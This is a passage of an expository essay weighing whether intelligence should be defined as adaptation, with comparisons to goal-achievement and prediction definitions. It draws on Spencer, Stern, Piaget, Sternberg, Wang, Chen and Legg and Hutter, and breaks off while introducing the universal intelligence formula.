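# Whether intelligence is best understood as adaptation to changing environments

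## What "adaptation" and "intelligence" mean here

For about as long as psychologists have tried to measure intelligence, they have described it as a capacity to adapt. The description still appears in encyclopedias and in work on artificial intelligence, but there have always been other definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy from reference books, psychologists and AI researchers. The World Book Encyclopedia defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment. Others name abstract thinking, the capacity to learn or success in reaching goals, and the psychologist Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure.

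The adaptation definition is the view that intelligence is the ability to adapt to one's environment. Its main rivals are the goal definition, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many environments, and the learning-efficiency definition, on which it is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its existing knowledge and experience. Some critics add that intelligence shows far more in changing one's surroundings than in fitting in with them. This dispute over a word gets mixed up with several factual claims: that changing environments favour learning, that unstable conditions help to explain the large human brain, and that humans are unusually adaptable. People easily confuse the definition and these claims with one another, partly because "adaptation" has at least four meanings.

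### Four things called adaptation

A polar bear illustrates all four. Its thick fur is an evolved adaptation, meaning a trait that spread by natural selection because it helped the organisms that had it. Biologists also use "adaptation" for the process that produced the fur, in which bears with warmer coats left more descendants over many generations. That process happens to populations. A colony of bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic without any single bacterium changing, because the susceptible ones die and the resistant ones multiply.

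A bear that learns where seals come up to breathe, by contrast, has changed within its own lifetime in a way that makes it fit its conditions better. This report calls such a change adjustment. Plenty of adjustment involves no learning. Herbert Spencer, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1855), gives the example of an animal that breathes faster when the air around it turns colder.

Finally, a pregnant polar bear digs a den in the snow and gives birth inside, where it is much warmer. She has changed her surroundings rather than herself. (Biologists speak of niche construction when organisms alter their environment and so change the pressures on themselves and others.) Whether to call this adaptation is partly a matter of taste. The Encyclopedia Britannica entry in Legg and Hutter's collection does, since it includes changing oneself, changing the environment and finding a new one. But a definition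 this broad covers almost all successful behaviour. It also removes the disagreement about whether intelligence works by changing its possessor to suit the world or by changing the world to suit its possessor, without settling it.

One act can fit more than one of these descriptions. When the bear digs a den, she changes her surroundings, but the urge to dig is an evolved adaptation, and she adjusts her digging to the snow she finds.

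### Adapted and adaptable

An animal can be well adapted to one set of conditions without being very adaptable, that is, able to do well across many conditions, including changing ones. The polar bear is very well adapted to sea ice, but much of what makes it formidable is of little use without the ice. The brown rat is more adaptable. It would soon die on the ice, but it eats almost anything and lives in sewers, barns, docks and apartment blocks on every continent except Antarctica. Biologists would say the rat has a wider niche, meaning it can survive and reproduce in a wider range of conditions.

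Spencer had a purer example than the bear, the microscopic organism that turns snow red. It can spread across large tracts of the Arctic in a single night, but when the snow melts it dies instead of adjusting.

Adaptability alone does not show that an animal is intelligent. Rats succeed partly because they learn, but also because they eat a broad diet and breed very fast, neither of which takes any thought. Spencer noticed the same difficulty with the tree and the tortoise. A trunk or a shell protects its owner from knocks that a softer creature would have to notice and dodge, so trees and tortoises outlive far livelier organisms while responding to far less. Long survival in a changeable world is therefore weak evidence of intelligence unless one knows how the organism survived. An animal can also be both adapted and adaptable, since the rat's ability to learn about food is as much a product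 of natural selection as the bear's coat.

### Genes, learning and culture

Populations and individuals can change on three timescales. Poison is a convenient example because both rats and people have had to deal with it.

Genetic change is the slow way to adapt. When farmers and city authorities began using the poison warfarin against rats around 1950, rats that happened to carry protective gene variants survived and bred, and resistant populations appeared within about a decade. That is fast for genetic change, because rats breed quickly. In a species with a generation of twenty-five years, the same number of generations would take centuries.

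An individual animal can learn from a single meal. A rat that eats a little of an unfamiliar food and falls ill will avoid the taste afterwards. But learning this way is risky, because the rat has to survive the illness, and what it learned is lost when it dies.

Culture, meaning what individuals learn from one another, lies in between. A child who is told which mushrooms are deadly doesn't have to learn by trial and error. Such knowledge can spread through a population in days, far faster than any gene, and can also last for many lifetimes. Humans also improve knowledge and tools over generations beyond what one person could invent, which anthropologists call cumulative culture. So the statement that humans adapted to the Arctic could mean that their bodies evolved, that the newcomers learned quickly, or that earlier generations had passed down techniques such as sewing waterproof seams.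 Only the second meaning is straightforwardly about the intelligence of the individuals.

### From Spencer to Wechsler

Spencer, the English philosopher who later coined "survival of the fittest", published his book on psychology four years before *On the Origin of Species*. He defined life as "the continuous adjustment of internal relations to external relations", and held that intelligence "of all degrees" consists of this kind of adjustment.

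Spencer explained the formula with letters. Some change in the surroundings, A, tends to bring on another, a. When A acts on a lifeless thing, it only leaves an effect. When A acts on an organism, it sets off an inner change, C, which leads to a further change, c, that fits a in time, place or intensity. When a stag catches a scent on the wind and bolts, its flight is a response to the hunter's approach and not merely to the smell. Spencer used this to exclude the storm-glass, a weather instrument in which crystals form as bad weather comes on. The crystals react to the air, but they set off no further change in the glass that anticipates the storm.

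Spencer doubted that an adjustment already completed, such as the structure of an adult body, counts as continuous adjustment. This is close to the modern distinction between an evolved adaptation and adjustment. He also thought that higher organisms live in more variable environments, because land animals have to cope with seasons and search for food, while the sea offers steady temperatures and food that drifts past. The idea that change and intelligence go together is therefore at least as old as 1855. However, Spencer argued for it by comparing broad groups of organisms, and such comparisons cannot show which of the two produced the other.

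The psychologists who built the first intelligence tests narrowed all this to the mind. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet called judgment the fundamental faculty and described it as good sense, practical sense, initiative and "the faculty of adapting one's self to circumstances", in a passage that New Learning Online's *Binet's Intelligence Test* reprints. Adapting is one of several descriptions of judgment in that passage, and he went on to name judging, comprehending and reasoning well as the essential activities. Writers nevertheless often list him among the supporters of the adaptation definition.

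William Stern, in Germany, committed himself much further. In a 1912 book he defined intelligence as a general ability to adapt one's thinking consciously to new demands, or "general intellectual adaptability to new tasks and conditions of life", as Heinemann (2023) translates part of the definition in *Almost Forgotten Research Contexts*. The word "consciously" excludes reflex and instinct, and "new" excludes routine. The same book introduced the intelligence quotient. Binet had subtracted a child's age from the age level of the child's test performance. Stern instead divided the age level by the child's age, so an eight-year-old who performs like a typical ten-year-old scores 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25. This quotient compares a child with other children on a set of tasks, and it reflects adaptability to new conditions only if the chosen tasks require it. Kovacs and Pléh (2023), in *William Stern*,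 describe him as a sharp critic, late in his career, of the idea that a quotient could sum up a person's intelligence.

Problems with defining intelligence as adaptation were already visible by 1921, when the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading psychologists what they took intelligence to be. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Stephen Colvin argued that "adaptability to new problems" was too narrow because it excludes animals that learn only by trial and error, and that "mental adaptability to the environment" was too broad because it includes the instincts of ants, bees and wasps. He preferred to define intelligence as the capacity to learn, though he observed that the tests of the day mostly measured what people had already learned. Rudolf Pintner, another contributor, still defined intelligence as adaptation, but only to relatively new situations, and stressed ease in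 breaking old habits.

David Wechsler, whose test batteries are still among the most widely used, loosened the wording again. He defined intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's collection, as an ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. Dealing effectively with a cold room can mean getting used to it or changing it by lighting the stove, and the word "purposefully" adds goals to the definition. Later psychologists, including Jean Piaget and Robert Sternberg, returned to adaptation and based whole theories on it.

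### Three questions in one

In a 1963 paraphrase of Darwin, the American management professor Leon Megginson wrote that the species that survives is neither the strongest nor the most intelligent but the most adaptable to change. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *The evolution of a misquotation* explains that this popular line is not Darwin's own. The line contrasts intelligence with adaptability, so it is weak support for defining intelligence as adaptation.

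It also conflates what a trait is with what happens to those who have it. Whether intelligence is adaptation can be a question about what intelligence is, why it evolved, or what it lets its possessor do, and a yes to one of these does not imply a yes to the others.

Suppose that unstable climates did favour larger brains in human ancestors. That would bear on why intelligence evolved, but the climate might have favoured a general ability to reach goals, with getting through droughts as one use of it among many. Then the goal definition could be right even though adaptation to change explains the history. Or suppose that the adaptation definition is right. Big brains could still have evolved in a placid forest, through rivalry among members of the same group. (A defender might answer that rivals are part of the environment. Spencer said as much: for him, other creatures supply the most important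 changes an animal has to meet. But "changing environments explain intelligence" then covers the social explanation as well as the climatic one, and becomes much harder to test.)

What intelligence makes possible is a third question. Spencer mentions the trained navigator who calculates a ship's position at sea. Intelligence lets people do that, and it has helped them live on nearly every coast in the world, but the human brain reached its present size long before anyone calculated a position at sea. A brilliant prisoner in a bare cell can do very little about the conditions there but is no less brilliant. For a machine, the question of why its intelligence evolved hardly arises, at least in the biological sense, but the other two questions still apply.

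### What would make one definition better than another

A definition is more like a choice than a fact that evidence can in principle establish, such as why brains grew or what they let people do. Calling one definition the best therefore requires a standard for choosing. Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher who worked on logic and the language of science, proposed one in 1950 while trying to clarify "probability". His procedure, which he called explication, replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that does some theoretical job better. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) describes the steps. One first clarifies the old concept informally, using cases where it plainly does or does not apply, then lays down rules for the new concept and judges it by four tests, each a matter of degree.

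- Similarity to ordinary use: the new concept should be usable in most of the cases where people used the old one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives a deliberately silly failure, intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres. But there is slack. "Fish" once covered whales, and biologists did well to replace it with a concept that leaves whales out.
- Exactness: the rules for using the concept should be clear enough to tie it to other scientific concepts, as a temperature in degrees does and "warm" does not.
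- Fruitfulness: the concept should allow people to state many general laws.
- Simplicity, which comes last and serves mainly to choose between candidates that have done well on the rest.

Spencer's formula shows that a definition can sound exact without being exact. He claimed that the degree of life rises with the degree of correspondence between organism and environment. He dealt with the tortoise, which outlives the dog, by arguing that if a longer life counts as more life, then the tortoise's longer series of responses counts as more correspondence, and if the dog's busier life counts as more life, then its busier responses count as more correspondence. Because he had no rule for measuring correspondence, the law holds whichever animal ranks higher, and the comparison could not have counted against it.

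The adaptation definition looks weakest on similarity to ordinary usage. The online encyclopedia Citizendium's *Intelligence (biology)* takes the broad view to its conclusion and finds intelligent behaviour in a plant that bends with the sun and a bacterium that swims towards food. Most people would not call either intelligent. For Carnap, this mismatch counts against the definition but does not refute it, since excluding whales from the fish also departed from ordinary usage. That exclusion gave biologists a grouping about which they could say a great deal, but it is harder to see what anyone gains by calling the plant intelligent. If every organism is intelligent because evolution has fitted it to its surroundings, "intelligent" adds little to "alive". Narrower versions like Stern's avoid this problem, but they need an account of what makes a situation new.

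The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap answered that many such problems arise only because ordinary language is vague, and go away once the language improves. That seems right for some questions about intelligence but too simple for others. A researcher can harmlessly define intelligence as adaptability within a study. But if the results are then described in everyday language, readers may think a hardy weed is "smarter" than they had supposed, when the study showed only that it is adaptable.

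Carnap's method allows a term to have several replacements for different purposes, and none is the only correct one. He concluded that "probability" had been used for two concepts, the support that evidence gives a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that many disputes arose because people had different concepts in mind. "Intelligence" may also cover more than one concept. Chen applies the four tests to six definitions, including adaptation to the environment, but prefers a seventh that combines predicting the future with benefiting from the prediction. Someone who gave more weight to similarity, or less to ease of measurement, could apply the same tests and prefer a different definition.

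Fruitfulness also makes the facts relevant to how we define intelligence. If changing conditions consistently favour learning, and if they help to explain which animals have large brains, then defining intelligence in terms of adaptation is useful because it makes those regularities easy to state. If brains grew mostly for other reasons, the adaptation definition loses that support, though it might still be the most useful one for a psychologist who wants to know how a child will cope with a new school.

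## The case for defining intelligence as adaptation

A child who starts at a new school at first treats it like the old one. She puts up her hand to speak, lines up when the bell rings and expects a spelling test on Friday. Where those habits fail, she changes them. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, built his account of intelligence on these two processes. He used "assimilation" for handling something new with an existing pattern of thought or action, and "accommodation" for changing the pattern when the new thing doesn't fit.

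Almost every act involves both assimilation and accommodation. A baby who can grasp a rattle will grasp a ball in the same way, which is assimilation, but has to open the hand wider to do it, which is accommodation. Piaget thought that pretend play is nearly pure assimilation (a cardboard box becomes a car because the child wants a car), that imitation is nearly pure accommodation, and that intelligence keeps the two in balance. The computer scientist Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), quotes Piaget's description of intelligence as "the most highly developed form of mental adaptation". Piaget had trained as a zoologist and meant the comparison with biology seriously. A body turns food into its own tissue, but it also has to adjust to the food it gets.

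Piaget's account answers one worry about the adaptation definition, that it makes intelligence a kind of obedience. A mind that only accommodated would copy whatever was in front of it, but for Piaget adaptation also involves assimilation, which means fitting new experience into what the mind already understands. However, he was describing how thinking develops in children generally, so his account offers little help in judging which of two people adapts better, let alone how a person compares with a machine.

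### Sternberg's case against the IQ score

The American psychologist Robert Sternberg wanted to compare people, but he thought his colleagues were doing it badly. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* quotes his 1985 definition of intelligence as mental activity directed toward "purposive adaptation to, selection and shaping of real-world environments" that matter to one's life. Someone with a difficult boss can learn to put up with him (adapting), persuade him to behave differently (shaping) or find another job (selecting).

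*A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2019) uses the example of cockroaches to explain why adapting in the narrow sense is not enough. Cockroaches have existed for roughly 300 million years, yet nobody ranks them among the more intelligent animals. They have only a limited ability to shape and select their environments, so Sternberg uses a broad sense of adaptation that includes shaping and selecting environments as well as adapting to them. This explains why cockroaches don't rank higher, but like the Encyclopedia Britannica's definition, it makes changing the world a form of adaptation only by defining it that way.

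Sternberg says that almost all definitions of intelligence agree on adaptation. The American Psychological Association's 1995 statement, reproduced in *Intelligence as a Developing Function*, gives this some support, since it includes adapting effectively to the environment among the abilities in which people differ. But a well-known definition that 52 professors signed in the 1990s, discussed in *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024), lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought and learning, and does not mention adaptation. Sternberg counts it as agreement anyway, on the grounds that people learn and reason in order to adapt. One can accept that people reason in order to adapt, however, without accepting that reasoning is adaptation.

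Sternberg objects to IQ scores partly because of how psychologists justify them. In his book *Adaptive Intelligence*, he complains that tests began as a way to predict how people would do in the real world, but researchers then set out to explain the scores themselves. They check a new test against older tests, which is circular if the question is whether any of them measures intelligence. They also check it against school grades and success at work, which matter a great deal in some cultures and hardly at all in others. Sternberg adds that height also correlates with many kinds of success, though nobody calls it intelligence.

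His favourite counterexamples come from places where people need skills that academic tests don't measure. Among the Yup'ik of Alaska, he and his colleagues found that children could take a dog sled from one fishing village to another, across scores of miles of frozen tundra without obvious landmarks, a journey that would kill most of their teachers. He reports that even within the United States, practical intelligence correlates only very weakly with academic intelligence.

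A defender of the tests can accept most of this. *Neuroenergetics and "General Intelligence"*, an article on the brain's energy supply that discusses Sternberg's theory in passing, agrees that each culture decides what good adaptation is. But it argues that much the same resources probably help people adapt anywhere, including the brain's capacity to produce energy and access to knowledgeable teachers. On that view, a standard test gives an acceptable estimate of how well someone has adapted to a culture that relies on verbal and numerical skills. This seems a fair compromise. School is a large part of the environment for a child in Chicago, so a test that predicts grades measures something about how she copes with her environment, but that doesn't justify ranking the Yup'ik child by the same score.

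Sternberg's alternative is also hard to measure, and psychologists have not turned his 1985 theory into a clinical test. Researchers have had more success measuring small parts of it. *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* describes five tasks based on his ideas, in which participants propose hypotheses, design experiments, draw conclusions, review a mock paper and decide as editors whether to publish one. These tasks resemble a scientist's work more than a number series does, but they cover only one occupation.

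Sternberg then makes a more contentious argument. IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, while people heated the climate, bred resistant bacteria by overusing antibiotics and caused air pollution that now contributes to about 4.2 million deaths a year. If intelligence is adaptation, he argues, this behaviour is unintelligent whatever the scores of those responsible. He says that blaming greed and short-term thinking rather than a lack of intelligence works only for someone who already defines intelligence as what the tests measure.

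The weak point in Sternberg's argument is his use of the tragedy of the commons, in which each farmer gains by putting more cattle on a shared pasture until no grass is left. Sternberg treats the outcome as a failure of the farmers' intelligence. But a farmer who foresees it and holds his own cattle back loses out, and the grass disappears anyway. The farmers lack an enforceable agreement, and they can't get one through insight alone. Sternberg also calls individual adaptation a biologically vacuous idea because evolutionary biologists study species and larger groups. That is hard to reconcile with ordinary evolutionary theory, in which traits usually spread because they benefit the individuals that carry them, even when the species gains nothing.

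### Wang's definition

Wang came to define intelligence as adaptation because he was dissatisfied with computers. Many researchers define AI as the ability to solve hard problems, but once a program solves one by following a routine, people stop treating the problem as a sign of intelligence. This is the reason for the old saying that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Few people would call a program that sorts names intelligent, even though it sorts better than any clerk. Wang concluded that intelligence depends on how a system works, not on how many problems it can solve.

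On Wang's definition, an information-processing system is intelligent to the extent that it can adapt to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is sufficient when the system already has a perfect procedure for its problem, and resources are sufficient when it has what it needs, chiefly time, to carry out that procedure. A pocket calculator adding two numbers has sufficient knowledge and resources, but a dispatcher at a courier firm often lacks both, and her job illustrates the three conditions that Wang sets.

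- She is finite. She can remember and work out only so much at once, so she has to decide what deserves her attention.
- She works in real time. New orders arrive while she is still busy with earlier ones, and a perfect plan is worthless if it comes too late.
- She is open to new tasks. Nobody can list in advance what customers will ask for, and she has to do something sensible even when a request is beyond her present skills or contradicts what she believed.

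A lookup table, which stores a ready answer for every possible input, cannot cope with these conditions. Its maker would have to write down answers to questions nobody has thought of yet, and enlarging the table would soon exhaust any finite memory. An ordinary fixed program is more compact, but it still assumes that its designer knew the right procedure beforehand and that there will be time to run it. If such a program took over the dispatcher's job, it would go on doing what it did before. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is this "constant and invariant ability", which may be very impressive and which people call instinct in animals and computation in machines.

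Wang also restricts "adapt" to change that happens within one system's lifetime and depends on its experience. This excludes evolution, in which variations arise regardless of experience and experience only determines which ones survive. He counts attempts that fail, so a system that revises its behaviour based on its past has adapted even if the future turns out so different that the revision does harm.

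### Two programs and a bridge

Suppose a courier's van has to cross a river many times. The bridge takes 20 minutes and the tunnel takes 30. A fixed program always sends the van over the bridge. An adaptive program starts with correct estimates of both times and chooses the route with the lower estimate, except on every tenth trip, when it tries the other route in case conditions have changed. After each trip, it replaces the estimate for the route it used with the average of the old estimate and the time the trip took.

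For the first ten trips nothing changes, and the adaptive program loses ten minutes by testing the tunnel. Then roadworks raise the bridge time to 50 minutes. The adaptive program sends the van into the jam once, raises its estimate for the bridge to 35 minutes, and switches to the tunnel. It tests the bridge again on the twentieth trip, which raises the estimate to 42.5. The roadworks then end, and the fixed program's route, the bridge, is immediately the faster one again. The adaptive program doesn't test the bridge until the thirtieth trip, which lowers its estimate only to 31.25, still above the tunnel's 30. It goes back to the bridge only after another test on the fortieth trip.

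| Trips | Bridge time | Fixed program, total minutes | Adaptive program, total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 20 | 200 | 210 |
| 11–20 | 50 | 500 | 340 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 400 | 580 |
| All | | 1,100 | 1,130 |

Over the forty trips, the fixed program takes less time in total. If the roadworks had lasted for twenty trips instead of ten, the adaptive program would have taken 1,160 minutes and the fixed program 1,400. This is what Wang expects. He says that instinct is simpler and more efficient in a static environment, that nothing works in a completely unpredictable one, and that intelligence has the advantage where conditions change, but not too fast or too radically. The example also suggests why he prefers to judge the attempt to adapt, since the adaptive program works the same way in both cases and whether it does better depends on how long the roadworks last.

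One might object that the adaptive program is also fixed, because its rule for updating estimates never changes. Wang accepts that every computer runs on algorithms at some level, but in an adaptive system the designer doesn't fix the answer to each problem, and the same problem can get a different answer later. In principle, someone could still imitate the program with a table that lists what to do after every possible history of trips. But even for a choice between two roads, if a trip can take any whole number of minutes from 1 to 60, a table covering all histories of ten trips needs 60<sup>10</sup> rows, or about 600 million billion.

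By Wang's standard the van program is still barely intelligent, because it cannot accept new tasks, such as a request to get frozen fish to the ferry by five. His own system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), is meant to be more open. It measures how far its experience so far supports each belief, revises beliefs as evidence comes in, and divides its time among competing tasks by priority.

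Today's large language models are hard to classify under Wang's definition. Developers usually freeze a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, before release, so it carries nothing from one conversation to the next without added memory. In 2019, Wang doubted that deep learning suited a system that has to learn piece by piece in real time. Within one long task, however, a current model can take on an unfamiliar request, detect that an attempt has failed and try another way. It is then changing in response to experience, with limited knowledge and time, so this should count as adaptation under his definition, even if much of the change is lost when the session ends.

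Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* turns the idea into a graph of problem-solving ability over time. A fixed program gives a flat line, however high up, while a learner gives a rising one, and the slope indicates intelligence. A chess program that arrives with a grandmaster's skill and never changes has a slope of zero. A beginner that improves has a positive slope even while it loses every game to the first. This would explain why tests that work for children can mislead about machines. Children start with similar abilities, so a ten-year-old who performs like a twelve-year-old has probably learned faster, whereas an engineer can build the answers into a machine. (The proposal comes close to the learning-efficiency definition of the AI researcher François Chollet.)

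However, the graph doesn't fit well with Wang's insistence on the attempt to adapt, because a slope measures results. When the bridge reopens, the van program does worse than its rival because of what it has learned. A slope also flattens as someone nears mastery of a task, and it would be odd to say that a chess player becomes less intelligent as she approaches perfection.

### Who agrees with Wang

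According to Chen, 56% of respondents to a survey agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share among nine definitions. *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Monett and Lewis, 2018) reported the survey as preliminary. Chen describes the respondents as experts, including researchers and AI engineers, and Monett and Lewis describe them as a cross-section of professionals.

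The invitation was open to more people than either description suggests. In *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, Lewis asked readers to pass it on to anyone who might be interested, and allowed anonymous answers. The respondents therefore selected themselves, and it is hard to say whose opinion the 56% represents. Lewis signed the invitation for a group called the AGI Sentinel Initiative, so it may have disproportionately reached people interested in artificial general intelligence, a field in which Wang is prominent. The figure also measures only agreement with a statement, so someone who agreed with Wang's definition could have preferred another. It doesn't distinguish people who liked the word "adapt" from people who liked the part about insufficient knowledge and resources. The survey is decent evidence that many people who think about AI find the definition reasonable,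 but it is weak evidence of anything like a consensus.

### Bacteria, tardigrades and migrating birds

The most common complaint about defining intelligence as adaptation is that the definition includes too much. Gignac and Szodorai suggest that the capacity to adapt may be "excessively broad", because many different factors can lead to adaptation. Chen's examples of what the definition would include are bacteria, viruses that infect several host species, and tardigrades, microscopic animals that withstand freezing and high pressure. Citing Gignac and Szodorai, he adds migrating birds, whose journeys help them survive but are partly inborn.

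Against a dictionary definition such as "the ability to adapt to the environment", the complaint is a strong one. It does much less damage to Wang's. A tardigrade's tolerance of cold is an evolved adaptation, and so are the inborn part of a bird's migration and a bacterial colony's resistance to a drug. Wang excludes all three. There is a remainder. A bacterium adjusts its swimming according to whether food has just been getting more plentiful, and a bird may use landmarks that it remembers from last year. But Wang treats intelligence as a matter of degree, so he can credit the bird with a little and the bacterium with next to none. (Chen's list also includes jumping spiders, which seem a poor choice, since some of them work out how to approach their prey by trial and error.)

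Other defenders welcome the definition's breadth. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* treats adaptive behaviour as a better mark of intelligence than IQ, and notes that Binet, in a short text on single-celled organisms, concluded that they were intelligent. The broad usage therefore has a respectable history, though that doesn't show what biologists gain by it.

Gignac and Szodorai approve of the phrase "insufficient knowledge" because it implies that the problem is new to the system, but they would rather say so explicitly. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully through perception and cognition. For machines, they replace perception and cognition with computational algorithms. "Maximal" separates what people can do from what they usually bother to do. The two often differ, since the correlation between measured intelligence and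 typical intellectual engagement is only about 0.45.

Even if requiring novelty is enough to exclude tardigrades, requiring adaptation still makes a difference. A machine could reach a goal that is new to it by trying every possibility in turn, and be unchanged afterwards. That might count as intelligence under Gignac and Szodorai's definition. Wang would say it doesn't, and ordinary usage seems to support him, because people rarely call exhaustive search clever. But both definitions, like Stern's, depend on what counts as new, which is especially hard to say for a machine trained on a large part of everything people have written.

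### Foresight and success

Chen raises a different objection, that the adaptation definition neglects planning. An organism adapts to an environment that already exists, so the definition emphasizes how it reacts now over how it imagines the future. A gardener who builds a greenhouse in July, for example, is planning for frost that has not yet come.

But hardly anyone who defends the definition means adaptation in that sense. For Wang, adapting includes using past experience to predict future situations, and Sternberg says that an adaptively intelligent person has to look at the long term. The gardener has lived through winters and can predict the next one. Preparing for something that has never happened, such as the first impact of a large asteroid in recorded history, is a harder case. It doesn't refute the definition, because an adaptive system can reason from what it knows of other asteroids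 and of physics. But the reasoning then explains most of the preparation, and calling it "adaptation" adds little.

A deeper objection is that the definition confuses intelligence with one of its effects. Chen holds that we infer intelligence from successful adaptation, much as a doctor infers an infection from a fever. Two systems might do equally well in the same surroundings but differ greatly in intelligence, because one understands what it is doing and the other has habits that happen to work there.

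Sternberg and Wang must answer this differently. Wang can answer that he never defined intelligence by success. A doctor who follows the best available evidence has still adapted to what she knew, even if her patient dies. Sternberg cannot give this answer, because he judges behaviour by whether it helps people and their descendants survive, and he wants to count pollution against a civilisation's intelligence however carefully that civilisation reasoned.

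Wang's answer has its own problem, because if success doesn't count at all, a system that diligently revises its beliefs but never gets anything right could qualify as highly intelligent. He can reply that its revisions must make sense in light of its past experience, but then the definition depends on an account of good reasoning from evidence. Richard Sutton, one of several researchers who published replies to Wang's paper, put achieving goals first. Crosby and Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence: a reply to Wang*, propose the smaller change of giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. They point out that this would bring the definition closer to how people speak of intelligent animals and human experts. That seems right, since people would call someone clever despite many failures, but not someone who failed at everything.

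### Chen's verdict and his alternative

Chen assesses the adaptation definition on Carnap's four tests for a replacement concept, without giving numerical scores. The definition does badly on similarity to ordinary use, for the reasons given above about breadth, foresight and mental abilities, but very well on simplicity. He tries a less simple version that counts only adaptations that follow from an individual's beliefs and desires. This version is closer to ordinary use but harder to test, so he abandons it.

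He is more hopeful about exactness. One could train a person and a program to recognise faces in Japan, test whether both can do it in the United States, the Netherlands or Kenya, and treat the wider range as evidence of adaptation. But this test measures how well a skill transfers, so one of Wang's flat-line programs might pass without changing at all if its original training was good enough.

Chen thinks fruitfulness suffers because a fair test would have to cover every environment. A history teacher who is brilliant on the French Revolution may struggle with physics. Testers can add up results from many settings, but they can't list all of them, so the total will be biased towards the ones they choose.

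Wang had applied the same four tests seven years earlier and favoured his own definition, largely because it had guided his design of NARS. He and Chen disagree partly about how much weight each test deserves, since a definition can guide an engineer well but be of little use to someone who wants to score humans against machines. They also disagree partly because Chen discusses Wang's definition together with Legg and Hutter's, which is about achieving goals in many environments, and some of his objections apply more to the two combined than to Wang's alone.

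Chen proposes that intelligence is "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He includes benefit because prediction alone isn't enough. Two people may both foresee rain, but only one takes an umbrella. A weather-forecasting system predicts rain better than either, but most people don't call it intelligent. Benefiting, which he calls gainability, requires thinking of possible actions and judging how good their outcomes would be. The benefit need not be selfish, since someone may value their family above themselves.

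He also distinguishes reactive prediction, as when someone sees a truck coming and jumps aside, from spontaneous prediction, as when someone plans a route to a museum without being prompted by anything in view. Plants and fungi probably lack spontaneous prediction, which helps exclude them from his definition of intelligence. He concludes that the AI agents in wide commercial use lack either spontaneous prediction or gainability, and so are not intelligent. That conclusion already looks out of date for agents that plan long pieces of work, test their own guesses and revise the plan when a test fails.

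He prefers this definition mainly because it explains planning and because predictions are easy to check. To test a laundry robot, one could simulate a world with its own weather, ask the robot when to bring in the washing, and measure how damp the clothes end up. The experiment is sensible, and a person could take the same test. But the simulated world is only one of countless environments, so the difficulty Chen raised about testing adaptation applies here too. His preferred definition also does not obviously exclude bacteria unless it requires spontaneous prediction, and he can add that requirement only in the way that Wang could add insufficient knowledge.

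The two proposals are closer than Chen's verdict suggests, since Wang already describes adaptation as using experience to predict what comes next. They differ most over how to judge bad luck. Suppose a farmer studies thirty years of rainfall, plants accordingly and loses the crop to a drought unlike anything in the records. By Wang's definition, she adapted as well as anyone could with what she had, but Chen's definition counts the episode against her because her prediction was wrong and brought her no benefit.

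## The case for defining intelligence as achieving goals

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, developed the best-known version of the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals with his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. Under this version, losing a crop to a freak drought does not count against the farmer, because her intelligence depends on how she would fare across all the weather she might have met. Someone who plants by thirty years of records would do well in most of it.

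Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use an example to separate intelligence from luck. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" If the player says yes, she gets the note; otherwise he keeps it. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. But the man secretly plans to shoot her if she says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter hold that yes was still the intelligent answer, because it was the one most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

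### From ten definitions to one

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions by psychologists, including Binet, Pintner and Wechsler. They noticed that these definitions describe an individual dealing with an environment and refer to success or profit, which requires a goal. The psychologists also stress learning and adapting, so Legg and Hutter infer that the individual cannot know in advance what it will face. They summarize the definitions by saying that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a rat, a person or a program.

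Half of the ten definitions mention adapting or adjusting to the environment, but neither word appears in the summary. Legg and Hutter regard learning and adapting as implicit in it, since an agent that could do neither would not succeed in many environments.

Legg and Hutter picked the ten definitions for their similar outlook, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. In one of the ten, from 2003, the psychologist Sternberg defined intelligence as a person's skill at getting what they want out of life, given their society and culture. This is very close to the goal definition, though Sternberg later argued for adaptive intelligence.

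Many other definitions list mental abilities, such as reasoning and planning. Legg and Hutter instead treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities and leave open which ones produce it. This makes their definition easier to apply to machines, which might succeed by means that humans lack.

### The formula

To turn the summary into mathematics, Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent learns its goal from the reward, much as a dog that can't follow an explanation learns from treats what its trainer wants. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent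 agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

An agent's intelligence is then its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with more weight on simpler environments:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, or strictly a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
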